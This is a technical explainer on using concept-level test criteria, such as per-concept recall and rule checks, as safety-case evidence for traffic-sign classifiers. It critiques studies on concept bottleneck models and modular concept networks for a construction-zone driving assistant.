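# Concept-level performance criteria as safety evidence for machine-learning components

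## Why the accuracy of the final label is thin evidence for safety

Concept-level performance criteria are test requirements for a machine-learning component that cover both its output and the human-understandable features behind that output. For a classifier that names the traffic sign in a camera image, an ordinary test measures how often the name is right. A concept-level test also measures how often the classifier correctly detects the triangular shape, the red border and the symbol in the middle. Engineers want such criteria mainly where a wrong output can hurt someone. They have to argue before release that such a system is safe enough, and the accuracy of the final label supports that argument less well than it seems to.

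### The component and the argument around it

A machine-learning component is a trained model that does one defined job inside a larger system. *Applying Concept-Based Models for Enhanced Safety Argumentation* (Costa de Araujo, Balu and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a sign classifier in a car's construction-zone assistant. When the classifier reports a roadwork sign on a highway, the assistant prompts the driver to take back control. The classifier only passes a label to other parts of the car, so whether a wrong label does harm depends on what those parts do with it. Here the dangerous error is a missed sign, because the car then drives into the construction zone without prompting the driver to take over.

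A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. A case for motorways in daylight therefore does not cover country roads in snow.

Safety engineers often draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram notation that breaks a safety claim into sub-claims and links them to evidence. Its rules stand in SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021); SCSC is the Safety-Critical Systems Club, an English community interest company. A rectangle holds a claim, which the notation calls a goal. A circle, called a solution, makes no claim and only points to an item of evidence. Arrows run from a claim down to whatever supports it. A minimal diagram might have three boxes, one below the other:

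- Goal G1: The sign classifier meets its safety requirements on motorways in daylight.
- Goal G2: The sign classifier recognises at least 99% of roadwork signs.
- Solution Sn1: Test report on images that the developers kept out of training.

The arrow from G1 to G2 represents the claim that G1 is true if G2 is. The arrow from G2 to Sn1 represents the claim that the test report is enough to establish G2. A reader can reject the first step because G2 does not cover false alarms, for example, or the second because the report covers only a finite number of photographs. Larger diagrams add boxes for context, assumptions and the reasoning between claims, but SCSC states that using the notation does not establish the truth of the argument.

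The evidence at the bottom comes from verification and validation. Verification checks a component against its written requirements, while validation checks that those requirements and the component serve the intended use. An example from Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, shows why both are necessary. A car needs a detector that, at 50 metres from a crossing, identifies pedestrians on or near it in their correct position. The engineers turn this into a measurable rule for the model, which is that no box it draws around a pedestrian may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would hold the whole pedestrian. Verification involves measuring the boxes against this rule, and validation involves checking whether 10% is the right margin for that crossing and whether the rule leaves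 anything out. The rule by itself does not cover missed pedestrians, because a detector that draws no box around someone does not violate it.

### What the usual scores count

Take one class, "roadwork", and 1,000 test images, of which 20 show a roadwork sign. Every output falls into one of four groups. A true positive is a roadwork sign that the classifier labels "roadwork"; a false negative is a roadwork sign that it labels as something else. A false positive is some other sign that it labels "roadwork", and a true negative is another sign to which it does not give that label. Suppose the counts come out like this:

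| | Output "roadwork" | Any other output |
|---|---|---|
| Image shows a roadwork sign | 12 true positives (TP) | 8 false negatives (FN) |
| Image shows another sign | 3 false positives (FP) | 977 true negatives (TN) |

The three standard scores are then:

- accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) = 989 / 1,000 = 98.9%
- precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 12 / 15 = 80%
- recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 12 / 20 = 60%

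Accuracy is the share of all outputs that are right, precision is the share of "roadwork" outputs that are right, and recall is the share of actual roadwork signs that the classifier catches. A classifier with 98.9% accuracy here misses two in five roadwork signs. A classifier that never output "roadwork" would still reach 98.0% accuracy.

Recall averaged over the classes can still hide poor performance on one of them. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a public collection of sign photographs, has 43 classes. If a classifier reached 99% recall on 42 of them and 60% on roadwork signs, its average recall would still be 98.1%. To address this, safety engineers set a separate recall requirement for the class that matters. They can also restrict how errors are distributed. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) mentions limits on the number of successive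 errors and a requirement that errors be spread equally across classes. Successive errors matter because a car's camera records the same sign in many consecutive video frames. Eight misses spread over eight signs may do no harm, but eight in a row would cause the car to miss a sign altogether.

Even a well-chosen recall figure is only an estimate. Burton writes the condition for an acceptably safe component as a probability:

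P(G | A) ≥ AC

The requirement is that when the assumptions A about the input hold (daylight, say, or a sign within a certain distance), the output fulfils the guarantee G with a probability of at least AC, the acceptance criterion. This probability depends on the distribution of inputs the component will receive in use, which nobody can fully characterise for open roads. Testers therefore substitute a measured failure rate, the number of failures divided by the number of test inputs that satisfy A. This treats every input as equally likely and works well only if failures are spread evenly too. But particular conditions trigger failures, so a test set with few examples of those conditions will show few failures.

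The evidence is even weaker for classes with few test images. If the classifier had caught all 20 roadwork signs, its recall would be 100%, but a classifier that misses 14% of such signs would still get all 20 right about one time in twenty. A safety case that claims a lower failure rate needs a more precise estimate. Burton concludes that pass rates from testing a model only from the outside will typically not be enough, and that the safety case also needs arguments about weaknesses inside the model.

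### The requirement that nobody can write down

More test images would reduce the statistical problem but not the separate problem of what the requirement means.

For conventional software, one person writes a specification of what the program should do and another checks the program against it. The specification "roadwork signs shall be detected" does not allow that kind of check at the level of pixel values, where the model works. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the size that Costa de Araujo and colleagues use, is a list of 150,528 numbers, and no one can write out which lists are roadwork signs, including signs in rain, at an angle or half behind a branch. Developers instead collect labelled photographs, and the model generalises from them. The resulting difference between what people intend and what is in the written specification is called the semantic gap.

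"Pedestrian" is harder to specify than a traffic sign, which a public authority has at least drawn. In *A multi-level semantic web for hard-to-specify domain concept, Pedestrian*, Barzamini, Shahzad and colleagues (2021) ask whether a person riding or carrying a bicycle counts, and point out that no agreed definition answers the question. They mined books, encyclopaedias and news text for terms associated with the word, then compared these terms with the image collections developers use for training. Wheelchairs appeared in the text but not in most of the commonly used collections. A detector trained on a collection without them has in effect learned a definition of "pedestrian" that excludes wheelchair users, and testing it on more images from the same collection cannot reveal the omission. When the team added photographs of wheelchair users and retrained a detector, its accuracy improved.

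In a short position paper, *Toward requirements specification for machine-learned components*, Rahimi, Guo and colleagues (2019) urged requirements engineers to write explicit domain concepts into the specification and to use them to find gaps in both the dataset and the trained model. The wheelchair study, which shares an author with that paper, is one attempt to carry out this proposal.

### Right labels from unintended features

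The semantic gap matters more because a high label score does not show that the model has picked up the features people have in mind. Suppose most training photographs of roadwork signs also show orange barriers behind the sign. A model can then do well by responding to the barriers. If the test photographs come from the same roads, they show the barriers too and the score stays high, but on the road the model may miss a sign put up before the barriers arrive. This is usually called shortcut learning, which *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) describes as reliance on a rule that predicts well on the training distribution but is unstable when the distribution shifts.

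The barriers are invented, but the effect is well documented. *Noise or Signal* (2020) tested image classifiers on pictures whose backgrounds had been swapped or removed. For 35% of the images, a model with ordinary training needed the background to get the label right. That model is old, but *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) covered the main object in photographs from ImageNet, a large public image collection, and found some classes for which several network designs still detected the object in the background nearly every time. They seem to detect "basketball" from the players and the court, and "bearskin" (the tall fur hat) from military uniforms. Covering an object is an imperfect test, since the edge of the mask can leave a trace in neighbouring parts of the image, and what triggers each class was judged by visual inspection.

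In *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) set up a controlled comparison for traffic signs that would be nearly impossible with real photographs, where too many things vary at once. They report in the published summary that the importance of the background changes with the training images. They also caution against reading heavy use of the background simply as poor learning, because it can also reflect properties of the data and the task.

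The long dispute over shape and texture shows most clearly how little label accuracy reveals about the features a network relies on. As *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) recounts, Geirhos and colleagues made images in 2019 that combined the shape of one category with the texture of another, and found that the standard networks of the time mostly followed texture, while people mostly followed shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) instead weakened one kind of feature at a time, by shuffling patches of the image to break up local shape or smoothing the image to remove texture, and measured how much accuracy remained. By that test, 88.0% of the ImageNet classes depended more on local shape than on texture. The results are compatible because the mixed images show which feature networks follow when the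 two conflict, while the weakened images show how much ordinary recognition depends on each. The networks' accuracy on normal photographs could not have revealed either result.

### Concepts, and two ways to obtain them

A concept is a human-understandable feature, such as "triangular shape", that is either present in an input or absent. An input's concept vector has a one for each concept that is present and a zero for each that is absent. For example, if the concepts are white main colour, red border, triangular shape, round shape and construction-site symbol, in that order, a roadwork sign has the vector (1, 1, 1, 0, 1) and a yield sign has (1, 1, 1, 0, 0). The two differ only in the construction-site symbol. Listing the concepts gives the word "roadwork" in a requirement some content that a test can check, so Costa de Araujo and colleagues set a recall requirement for each concept of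 the roadwork sign.

An ordinary classifier outputs a label and no concept vector. One way to get the vector is to build the model differently. A concept bottleneck model first predicts the concepts and then computes its label from those predictions. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write it as

ŷ = f(g(x))

where x is the image, the concept predictor g turns it into predicted concepts ĉ = g(x), and the label predictor f turns those into the label ŷ. The image can affect the label only through ĉ. A person can therefore change one predicted concept by hand and watch what happens to the label. The price is that someone must annotate the training images with concepts, though the finished model needs no annotations in use.

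How the developers train the two parts affects how far the predicted concepts keep their human meaning. In independent training, f learns from the true concepts and g learns separately. Sequential training fits g first and then trains f on what g actually predicts, mistakes included. Joint training adjusts both at once to minimise

label error + λ × concept error

so that a small λ leaves room for the predicted concepts to move away from their annotated meaning wherever that helps the label. As λ approaches zero, nothing but the label counts and the model becomes an ordinary classifier.

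The other way is to leave the existing network unchanged and attach a concept probe, a small model that reads off whether a concept is represented in the network's inner layers. This suits a component that is already built, but the results are harder to interpret. Koh and colleagues compared the approaches on photographs of 200 bird species with 112 attributes such as wing colour. Their bottleneck models got 3.1% to 3.4% of the attributes wrong on average, while linear probes on a standard network got 9.3% wrong. A poor probe score may mean that the network never learned the concept, or that it holds the concept in a form that a simple probe cannot read. A good score does not show that the network uses the concept to choose its label. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* notes that shape information can remain in the inner layers of a network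 even when it does not determine the output. A probe can thus find "triangular" in a network whose label depends on orange barriers, whereas a bottleneck model has to compute its label from its concept predictions.

Neither method closes the semantic gap. The model still learns "triangular" from labelled pixels, and Koh and colleagues concede in a footnote that a model that has learned spurious correlations can still have high concept accuracy on a skewed validation set. However, both methods replace a vague requirement with several narrower ones, each of which the model can visibly fail.

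Testers score the concept outputs with a small set of measures:

- Concept recall is the share of inputs containing a concept in which the model detects it.
- Concept precision is the share of the model's detections of a concept in which the concept is really present.
- Label-concept agreement is how often right labels go with right concepts and wrong labels with wrong concepts.
- Rule consistency is the degree to which the outputs obey a stated rule between concepts, such as "an arm belongs to a person".
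- Stability under image changes is how far the concept outputs hold when the image changes in a way that should not matter, for example in brightness.

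## A traffic-sign classifier with a requirement for each concept

Costa de Araujo and colleagues tried several of these measures on the roadwork signs of their construction-zone assistant. They trained a concept bottleneck model on German traffic signs, wrote a recall requirement for each concept of the roadwork sign, and compared the model with an ordinary network. The task is easy compared with other driving tasks because a traffic sign consists of a few standard colours, shapes and symbols, so a reader can check by hand what most of the numbers mean. Some of them mean less than the paper suggests.

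### The photographs and the 43 concepts

The photographs come from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues recorded about ten hours of video on German roads in daylight in March, October and November 2010, then cut out the signs to get 51,840 images in 43 classes (*Man vs. Computer*, 2012). Every image is a close crop around one sign, so the classifier doesn't have to find the sign in the street scene. In a car, another component has to do that first, and any sign it fails to detect never reaches the classifier.

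The dataset contains 30 images of each physical sign, taken as the car drove past, so the 12,630 test images show only 421 different signs. None of these signs appears in the 39,209 training images that Hugging Face lists in its copy of the dataset. But errors still cluster by sign. In a 2011 competition on this dataset, the best entry made more than 15% of its errors on a single overexposed sign. A score on the test images is therefore less precise than a score on 12,630 images of different signs would be.

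That entry, a committee of neural networks, got 99.46% of the test images right. The best person tested got 99.22%, and the human average was 98.84%. The competition counted every error equally, so mistaking a curvy-road warning for a deer warning lowered the score as much as missing a roadwork sign.

Costa de Araujo and colleagues went through the 43 classes and described them with 43 concepts in five groups (the equal numbers are a coincidence):

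| Group | Concepts | Roadwork sign |
|---|---|---|
| Main colour | blue, red, white, yellow | white |
| Border colour | red, white | red |
| Shape | round, square, triangle, octagon | triangle |
| Number | single digits | none |
| Symbol | construction site, ice, diagonal stripes and others | construction site |

Each class has one row of 43 ones and zeros that record which concepts apply to it, and every image gets the row of its class. The table has 1,849 entries, whereas annotating the images individually would take more than two million.

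Because of the shortcut, a one in the concept vector means that signs of this type have the feature, whether or not it is visible in the image. The overexposed sign from the competition was a yellow diamond giving right of way, and glare hid most of its yellow centre in half of its images. If a model detects no yellow in such an image, the test counts a concept error, although there is hardly any yellow to detect.

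### From the image to the label

The concept predictor is an EfficientNet V2, a standard image network, pretrained on other images. It has 43 outputs, one per concept, each between 0 and 1. Outputs above 0.5 are set to 1 and the rest to 0. The label predictor is a much smaller network with two hidden layers of 64 nodes, and its only input is these 43 ones and zeros.

The team first trained the concept predictor for up to 20 passes through the training images. The loss scores each concept separately, so it does not prevent the network from detecting two shapes in one sign, or none. The team then trained the label predictor on the concept predictor's thresholded outputs for up to 15 passes.

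The threshold turns outputs of 0.51 and 0.99 alike into a one, so the label predictor receives the same input for a doubtful triangle as for an obvious one. Costa de Araujo and colleagues accepted this loss of information because unrounded outputs can carry details of the image that are unrelated to the named concept, a problem known as leakage.

For comparison, they trained a network with the same design as the concept predictor to output the label directly. They ran the experiment 50 times with different random starting values.

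### The six requirements, rewritten

The requirements start from SR1, "Roadwork signs shall be detected." The team refined it into six measurable requirements. SR1.1 and SR1.2 set a minimum recall and a minimum precision for the label "roadwork" and can apply to any classifier. SR1.3 to SR1.6 set a minimum recall for white main colour, red border, triangular shape and construction-site symbol, so they need a model with concept outputs.

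As printed, SR1.1 requires that for every image x with the true label "roadwork", the recall of x reaches a threshold θ. This cannot be meant literally, because recall belongs to a set of images and a single image has none. Let R be the set of test images that show a roadwork sign, and A the set of all test images. The six requirements then read:

- SR1.1: (images in R with output "roadwork") / (images in R) ≥ θ₁
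- SR1.2: (images in R with output "roadwork") / (images in A with output "roadwork") ≥ θ₂
- SR1.3: (images in R in which the model detects white main colour) / (images in R) ≥ θ₃
- SR1.4: the same for red border, with θ₄
- SR1.5: the same for triangular shape, with θ₅
- SR1.6: the same for construction-site symbol, with θ₆

The denominator in SR1.2 has to cover A. The printed version calculates precision, too, only on images whose true label is "roadwork". False positives are impossible among those images, so every classifier that detects at least one sign would score 100%.

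The paper does not mention that concept precision has the same problem. Every image in R has a one for white, red border, triangle and construction site, because all of them share the row of their class. If the model detects one of these concepts in an image from R, the detection is right by definition. With no false positives,

precision = TP / (TP + FP) = TP / (TP + 0) = 1

whatever the model does. Concept precision is informative only if the test includes signs that lack the concept. For a concept k, the two measures over all classes are:

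- recall(k) = (images in A in which k is present and the model detects it) / (images in A in which k is present)
- precision(k) = (images in A in which k is present and the model detects it) / (images in A in which the model detects k)

If 20 of 1,000 test images show roadwork signs, a defective model that detects a construction-site symbol in every image has 100% recall for that symbol. Its precision is also 100% when measured only within the roadwork class, but 2% over all classes.

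SR1.3 to SR1.6 are still right to measure recall within R, even if recall over all classes is also measured. White occurs on many signs, so a model could detect it on nearly all other signs but miss it on roadwork signs, with little effect on overall recall.

What they leave out is the other 39 concepts, all of which are absent from a roadwork sign. A model that detected "round" as well as "triangle" in every roadwork sign would pass all four concept requirements. Costa de Araujo and colleagues remark that it can be useful to measure the absence of a whole group, such as the digits, but none of the six requirements does so. The missing measure is a false-alarm rate for each absent concept j:

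false-alarm rate(j) = (images in R in which the model detects j) / (images in R)

One limit per group, on the share of roadwork images with any false detection in that group, would cover the same errors as 39 separate limits, so a safety engineer would probably not set all 39.

The authors also do not choose values for the thresholds. The four concept thresholds need to be stricter than a target for the whole sign. Suppose the model detects each of the four concepts in 99% of roadwork images. It detects all four in 99% of the images if the misses all fall on the same images, but in only 96% if they fall on different ones. To guarantee 99% regardless of the overlap, the four miss rates must add up to at most 1%, an average of 0.25% each.

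If a model makes no errors in n independent trials, its true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing at that confidence that the rate is below 0.25% therefore takes about 1,200 roadwork signs without a miss, but the test set has only 421 signs of all types.

The four concepts also differ in how much they narrow down the type of sign. Almost any warning sign is a white triangle with a red border, and only the symbol identifies it as a roadwork sign. Stallkamp and colleagues found that classifiers mostly confused warning signs with other warning signs, because they recognized the general shape but not the symbol. The smallest images in the dataset are 15 by 15 pixels, so they show very little of the symbol. A classifier is therefore most likely to fail SR1.6, the requirement for the symbol.

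But SR1.6 also adds the least to SR1.1. No other sign in the dataset has the construction-site symbol, so detecting the symbol and recognising the class are nearly the same task, and the same shortcuts work for both. A network that responds to orange barriers at the edge of the image can meet both requirements. Such shortcuts are less likely to work for white, red border and triangle, because the network has to detect these concepts on many signs in many places.

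The paper does not report the four concept recalls, so it shows how to write such requirements but not whether this model would meet any of them.

### What the concepts cost in accuracy

The paper does report how often the labels were right. Precision and recall are averages over the 43 classes, and "best" refers to the top results among the 50 runs:

| | Concept model, mean | Plain network, mean | Concept model, best | Plain network, best |
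|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.34% | 99.06% | 98.15% | 99.55% |
| Precision | 96.70% | 98.66% | 97.42% | 99.25% |
| Recall | 95.72% | 98.63% | 97.56% | 99.29% |

The authors call the average drop in accuracy relatively minor, but the concept model makes nearly three times as many errors as the plain network. It gets 2.66% of the labels wrong, or about 336 images, compared with 0.94%, or about 119 images, for the plain network. The concept model also scores below the average person in the 2012 comparison, while the plain network scores slightly above.

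The concept model's mean recall on roadwork signs is about 2% lower. The best concept model missed only one roadwork image, and the authors suggest that fine-tuning could shrink the gap to that level. This is optimistic, because the runs differ only in their random starting values and, as far as the paper describes the procedure, the best run was chosen by its results on the test images. Choosing a run this way overstates the model's performance, so a developer would need new images to measure it accurately.

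The authors also see room for improvement because the accuracy gap is smaller between the best runs (1.40 percentage points) than between the means (1.72). But the best plain network makes so few errors that the ratio of errors is worse for the best runs than for the means, with the best concept model making about four times as many.

They attribute the loss mainly to the threshold, and also mention the choice of concepts, the image preprocessing and the network design as things to improve. Koh and colleagues had found that the label predictor works best when it receives unrounded concept outputs, but the threshold rounds them to avoid leakage. *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of the field by Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), describes numerous open challenges and a fragmented set of methodological choices. The loss was measured for only one way of building such a model, and another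 might do better.

The trade-off is still awkward for a construction-zone assistant, because the concept model misses more roadwork signs on average than the plain network. On these figures, an engineer would have good reason to use the concept model only if its concept outputs made errors easier to find, in testing or on the road.

### Right labels with wrong concepts

Costa de Araujo and colleagues sorted the test images into four groups to see how label accuracy relates to concept accuracy. They counted an image's concepts as correct only if all 43 were correct.

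| | All concepts right | At least one concept wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Label right | 12,288 | 57 |
| Label wrong | 0 | 285 |

The label accuracy in this table is 12,345 / 12,630 = 97.74%, which matches neither the average run nor the most accurate one. The paper does not identify which run the table describes.

Label-concept agreement is the share of images in the top-left and bottom-right cells, (12,288 + 285) / 12,630 = 99.55%. Much of this agreement is expected because labels and concepts are both nearly always correct. If label errors and concept errors were independent, their rates in this table would produce an agreement of about 95.2%. A safety case that cites the agreement should also give this baseline.

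The right-hand column is more informative. Of the 342 images with a concept error, 57 (one in six) still got the right label. The paper considers this cell particularly critical and takes a high count as a sign that the model's explanations may not be trustworthy. Its example is a sign that ends an 80 km/h speed limit. The model labelled it correctly but detected a red border that the sign does not have, perhaps because of the dark background.

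These 57 cases show that the label predictor tolerates some errors in the concepts. It can't have bypassed them, because it has no other input. It learned from the concept predictor's actual outputs, so it can assign a class to a vector that matches no sign exactly. This helps it choose the right label, but an engineer who reads the concepts to find out why the model chose that label gets false information.

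The tolerance for concept errors can also be small. An ordinary 80 km/h sign is round and white with a red border and the digits 8 and 0, while the sign that ends the limit has diagonal stripes and no red border. With the false border added, the concept vector was one entry away from both "end of the limit" and "limit begins", but the label happened to be correct.

### What the zero in the table proves

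The model never mislabeled an image when it predicted all of the image's concepts correctly. The authors take this to mean that the model correctly classifies any correctly predicted set of concepts, and they cite the table as support for tracing the model's decisions back to the specified concepts. The first conclusion is correct, but establishing it takes much less than 12,288 successful tests.

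Let T(y) be the row of the concept table for class y. If all 43 concepts of an image are right, the label predictor f receives exactly T(y). It receives the same 43 numbers for every such image of that class, and since it always gives the same output for the same input, it gets either all of these images right or all of them wrong. With n(y) for the number of test images of class y whose concepts are all right, the bottom-left cell is

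the sum of n(y) over all classes y for which f(T(y)) ≠ y

The cell is zero if f has learned the correct label for each row. A developer could quickly check all 43 rows without using any photographs. Replacing the label predictor with a lookup table would make the cell zero by construction.

The result does help with debugging. Since the label predictor gives the right label for every correct concept vector, each of the 285 wrong labels in this run comes from a mistake in the concept predictor. Training the label predictor further on correct concept vectors would not help.

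Label-concept agreement does not show whether the concept outputs depend on the right parts of the image. A concept predictor could recognise a roadwork sign as a whole, by some shortcut, and then output the matching row of the table (white, red border, triangle, construction site). When it misclassified the sign, it would output the complete row of the wrong class. All its images would fall into the top-left and bottom-right cells, so its label-concept agreement would be 100%, higher than that of the real model, even though its "triangle" output would not come from detecting a triangle.

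The real concept predictor does not work purely in this way, because it could not then have added a red border to the end-of-limit sign. But the agreement table cannot show to what extent it works this way. Measuring that would require images in which the visible concepts differ from those normal for the class, such as a roadwork sign with its symbol covered, and labels that record what is visible in each image. Costa de Araujo and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem when they discuss threats to their results, warning that strongly correlated concepts make it hard to tell whether a model has learned each of them.

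### Counting wrong concepts is not measuring danger

False positives and false negatives do not indicate how badly the model failed, so the authors propose a measure of severity. The Hamming distance between two vectors of equal length is the number of positions in which they differ. For the true concept vector c and the predicted vector ĉ,

h(c, ĉ) = number of positions i with cᵢ ≠ ĉᵢ

A distance of 0 means all the concepts are right, and the maximum here is 43. The paper treats a higher distance as a more severe failure. It shows four images with concept errors, which allow a small test of this idea. The last column counts violations of a set of plausibility rules for use on the road.

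| True sign | Label output | Concepts missed | Concepts falsely detected | Distance | Rules broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roadwork | Yield | construction site | none | 1 | 0 |
| End of 80 km/h limit | End of 80 km/h limit | none | red border | 1 | 0 |
| Beware of ice/snow | Keep right | white, red border, triangle, ice | blue, round, arrow | 7 | 0 |
| Priority road | No entry | yellow, white border, square | none | 3 | 2 |

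The missed roadwork sign is the error that the exercise is meant to prevent, but its distance is 1, the lowest that any concept error can have. The end-of-limit sign with the correct label has the same distance, so ranking by distance puts the most dangerous of the four errors in this application level with the most harmless. The ice warning has a distance of 7, although it makes no difference to the construction-zone assistant whether the label is "ice" or "keep right", since neither label prompts the driver to take over.

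Signs with similar rows in the concept table are a small distance apart, and designers made related signs look alike without regard to what happens if a machine confuses them. Speed limits are an extreme case. *Towards Engineered Safe AI with Modular Concept Models* (Heidemann, 2024) describes the 120 km/h sign by its colours, its shape and the digits 0, 1 and 2. A 20 km/h sign differs only in lacking the digit 1, so a car that reads 20 as 120 makes an error of distance 1.

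Measuring severity would require a severity score for each pair of true and predicted labels, based on an analysis of what the car does next rather than on the number of wrong concepts. For this assistant, misreading "roadwork" as any other sign would get a high score, and most other confusions would get a score near zero.

The distance is more useful for sorting failures. If the model missed every concept in an image and detected three false ones, the image itself is probably faulty. For the ice warning, the authors suspect that the photograph's poor quality was to blame. A developer reviewing 285 errors can start with such images to find bad data, and can use the images at distance 1 to identify which features are hardest for the model.

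### Rules that a wrong sign can obey

The Hamming distance needs the true concepts, so it is available only in testing. For use on the road, Costa de Araujo and colleagues propose rules that need nothing but the model's output:

- Main colour: one concept.
- Shape: one concept.
- Border colour: at most one concept.
- Number: at most three concepts.
- Symbol: at most three concepts.

If an output breaks a rule, the system can flag the label as unreliable. Of the four pictured images, only the priority-road sign leads to an output that breaks any rules. Shadow and an obstruction cover part of the sign, and the model detected no concepts, so the output breaks the rules for both main colour and shape. The label predictor must still output one of 43 labels, and it output "No entry". The broken rules allow the system to flag this error, whereas a plain network would have given the same kind of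 wrong answer without such a warning.

The missed roadwork sign breaks none of these rules, because the model detected one main colour, one border colour, one shape and no symbol, which is a valid combination for a yield sign. The ice warning misclassified as "Keep right" also passes, because the model detected one main colour, one shape and one arrow.

More rules of the same kind would not help. The team derived the rules from the signs in the dataset, so all 43 rows satisfy them. No rule that all real signs satisfy can detect when the concept predictor turns one valid row into another. Even the strictest rule, which accepts only those 43 rows, would not catch the missed roadwork sign.

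A better choice of concepts would have caught it. A German roadwork sign is a triangle pointing up and a yield sign is a triangle pointing down, but the concept table has only one entry for both orientations. With separate concepts, a roadwork sign with an undetected symbol would become an empty upward triangle. No sign in the dataset looks like that, so a rule could flag it. The distance between roadwork and yield would also rise from 1 to 3. Stallkamp and colleagues found that simple edge features clearly separate upward from downward triangles, so orientation is easy to extract from the images.

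A concept list that gives each class its own row is enough for classification. For error detection, the rows must also differ enough that a single mistake does not produce another valid sign, at least for the classes where a mistake is dangerous.

The paper gives one example of a violation but no overall count. To judge the rules, a safety engineer would need to know how many of the 285 wrong labels the rules flag, and how many of the 12,345 right labels they flag needlessly. The second number matters because drivers will get annoyed and ignore an assistant that keeps flagging correct readings.

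### Harder objects, and what came after

Costa de Araujo and colleagues acknowledge that traffic signs are an unusually simple case, which is the main limit of their approach. For pedestrians, they expect defining and annotating the concepts to be hard without a systematic method. They also note that the concept predictor is still a black box. The bottleneck shows that the model detected "triangle" but not how it did so.

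The same authors published a two-page summary of the work in 2025. Later that year the research project that had funded it issued its final report, Klöss, Bohara and colleagues (2025), in *MANNHEIM*. The report lists modular neural networks, an improved safety argument and runtime metrics for interpretable networks among more than 80 results. It also includes a version of the construction-zone assistant that steers the car through the construction zone itself and responds to traffic cones instead of a roadwork sign. In a simulated drive, the team added monitors that check a perception component from the outside, for example for late outputs or low-confidence detections. Klöss and colleagues prefer such monitors partly because many bought-in components are hard to look inside. This is also an obstacle to requirements on concepts, because a supplier would have to deliver a model that outputs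 those concepts.

Fraunhofer IKS, the Munich institute where several of the 2024 paper's authors worked, was still presenting the idea in September 2025. A slide by Trapp (2025) lists the symbols for animals, snow and traffic lights as undetected and has the caption "Attention sign", with a note that no symbol was detected. If this is the system's intended output, it would suit the missed roadwork sign well. "Warning sign, symbol unreadable" is less specific than "Yield", but it is correct and would justify checking the sign again in the next video frame.

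## A traffic-sign classifier built from separately tested concept modules

To output a label such as "Warning sign, symbol unreadable", a model must distinguish an empty warning triangle from a yield sign. Heidemann, also at Fraunhofer IKS, changed the concept list so that the two signs differ in their concepts. Heidemann's classifier also has a separate network for each concept, called a concept module, whereas the one by Costa de Araujo and colleagues has a single network that outputs all the concepts. Each module is a ResNet-18, a small standard image network, and detects only whether one feature, such as a red border, is present. A final step combines the module outputs into a label.

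The modules are separate mainly to make maintenance easier. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles, provides for repeated rounds of testing and improvement. If all the concepts share one network, retraining it to fix one concept can make others worse, so the developer has to retest everything. With separate modules, the developer can retrain the construction-site module without changing the outputs of the others.

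### Counting the concepts in which two signs differ

The distance between two classes is the number of concepts in which they differ, which is the Hamming distance between their rows of the concept table. It is also the smallest number of concept errors that can turn one row into the other. A developer can calculate it before training anything.

Sixteen of the 43 classes are triangular: Yield and 15 warning signs (counting the sign that announces priority at the next intersection). Yield has the same colours and shape as the warning signs but no symbol. Fourteen of the warning signs have exactly one symbol concept, so each is at distance 1 from Yield. The children-crossing sign has two, "children" and "pedestrian", so it is at distance 2 from Yield. Any two of the fourteen are also 2 apart, since each has a symbol that the other lacks.

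Heidemann replaced "triangular" with separate concepts for upward and downward triangles, which brought the total to 44. This raised the distance from Yield from 1 to 3 for all fourteen single-symbol warning signs, including roadwork, and from 2 to 4 for children crossing. The distances among the warning signs did not change, so pedestrians and children crossing, for example, are still only 1 apart. Heidemann considers confusing those two signs unlikely to matter for safety, but adds that the final judgement depends on what the car does with the label.

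The split makes the German "No vehicles" sign Yield's nearest neighbour. That sign is a white disc with a red border and no symbol, so it differs from a yield sign only in shape. The split leaves the distance between the two at 2, so Yield is not at distance 3 from every class.

### Injecting errors into the concepts

Heidemann tested the split by corrupting the true concept vectors, without using any concept modules. At an error rate of 5%, the test changes a random 5% of the ones to zeros and a random 5% of the zeros to ones. Three methods then turned the corrupted vectors into labels. The simplest, the nearest-centroid classifier, chooses the class whose row in the concept table is closest to the corrupted vector. A decision tree applies a learned series of yes-or-no questions about the concepts, and a random forest combines the predictions of many such trees.

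With a single triangle concept, all three methods lost accuracy on Yield noticeably faster than on the other classes as the error rate rose. Heidemann also trained the trees and forests on vectors that contained 5% errors. This made them more robust for most classes, but results for Yield barely improved or got worse.

Training could not help because the vectors for yield and warning signs differ only in the symbol. A warning sign with a missed symbol produces the same vector as an intact yield sign, so no classifier can learn to separate them. Similarly, a yield sign with a falsely detected symbol produces the same vector as an intact warning sign.

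After the split, a yield sign with a false construction-site symbol is at distance 1 from Yield and distance 2 from Roadwork, so the nearest-centroid classifier still classifies it correctly. In Heidemann's test, accuracy on Yield fell much less than before, and accuracy on the other classes hardly changed.

Random errors are a mild test in that they do not reproduce failures with a shared cause. On a real road, glare or a branch can hide a sign's symbol and border at the same time, and all the modules receive the same bad image. Several modules may then fail together even though they are separate networks, so the robustness that Heidemann measured may not carry over to such images.

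### The missed roadwork symbol after the repair

Suppose that the modules detect the white colour, the red border and the triangle of a roadwork sign, but miss the construction-site symbol. The distances from this output to the rows of the concept table are:

| Class | One triangle concept | Separate up and down concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 0 | 2 |
| Roadwork | 1 | 1 |
| Each of the 13 other single-symbol warning signs | 1 | 1 |
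| Children crossing | 2 | 2 |

Before the split, the output matches Yield exactly. After the split, Yield is no longer the nearest class, but fourteen signs tie for nearest. A random choice among them would be right one time in fourteen, and a program that takes the first class in the dataset's numbering would always output "right of way at the next intersection". The construction-zone assistant would therefore still usually fail to prompt the driver.

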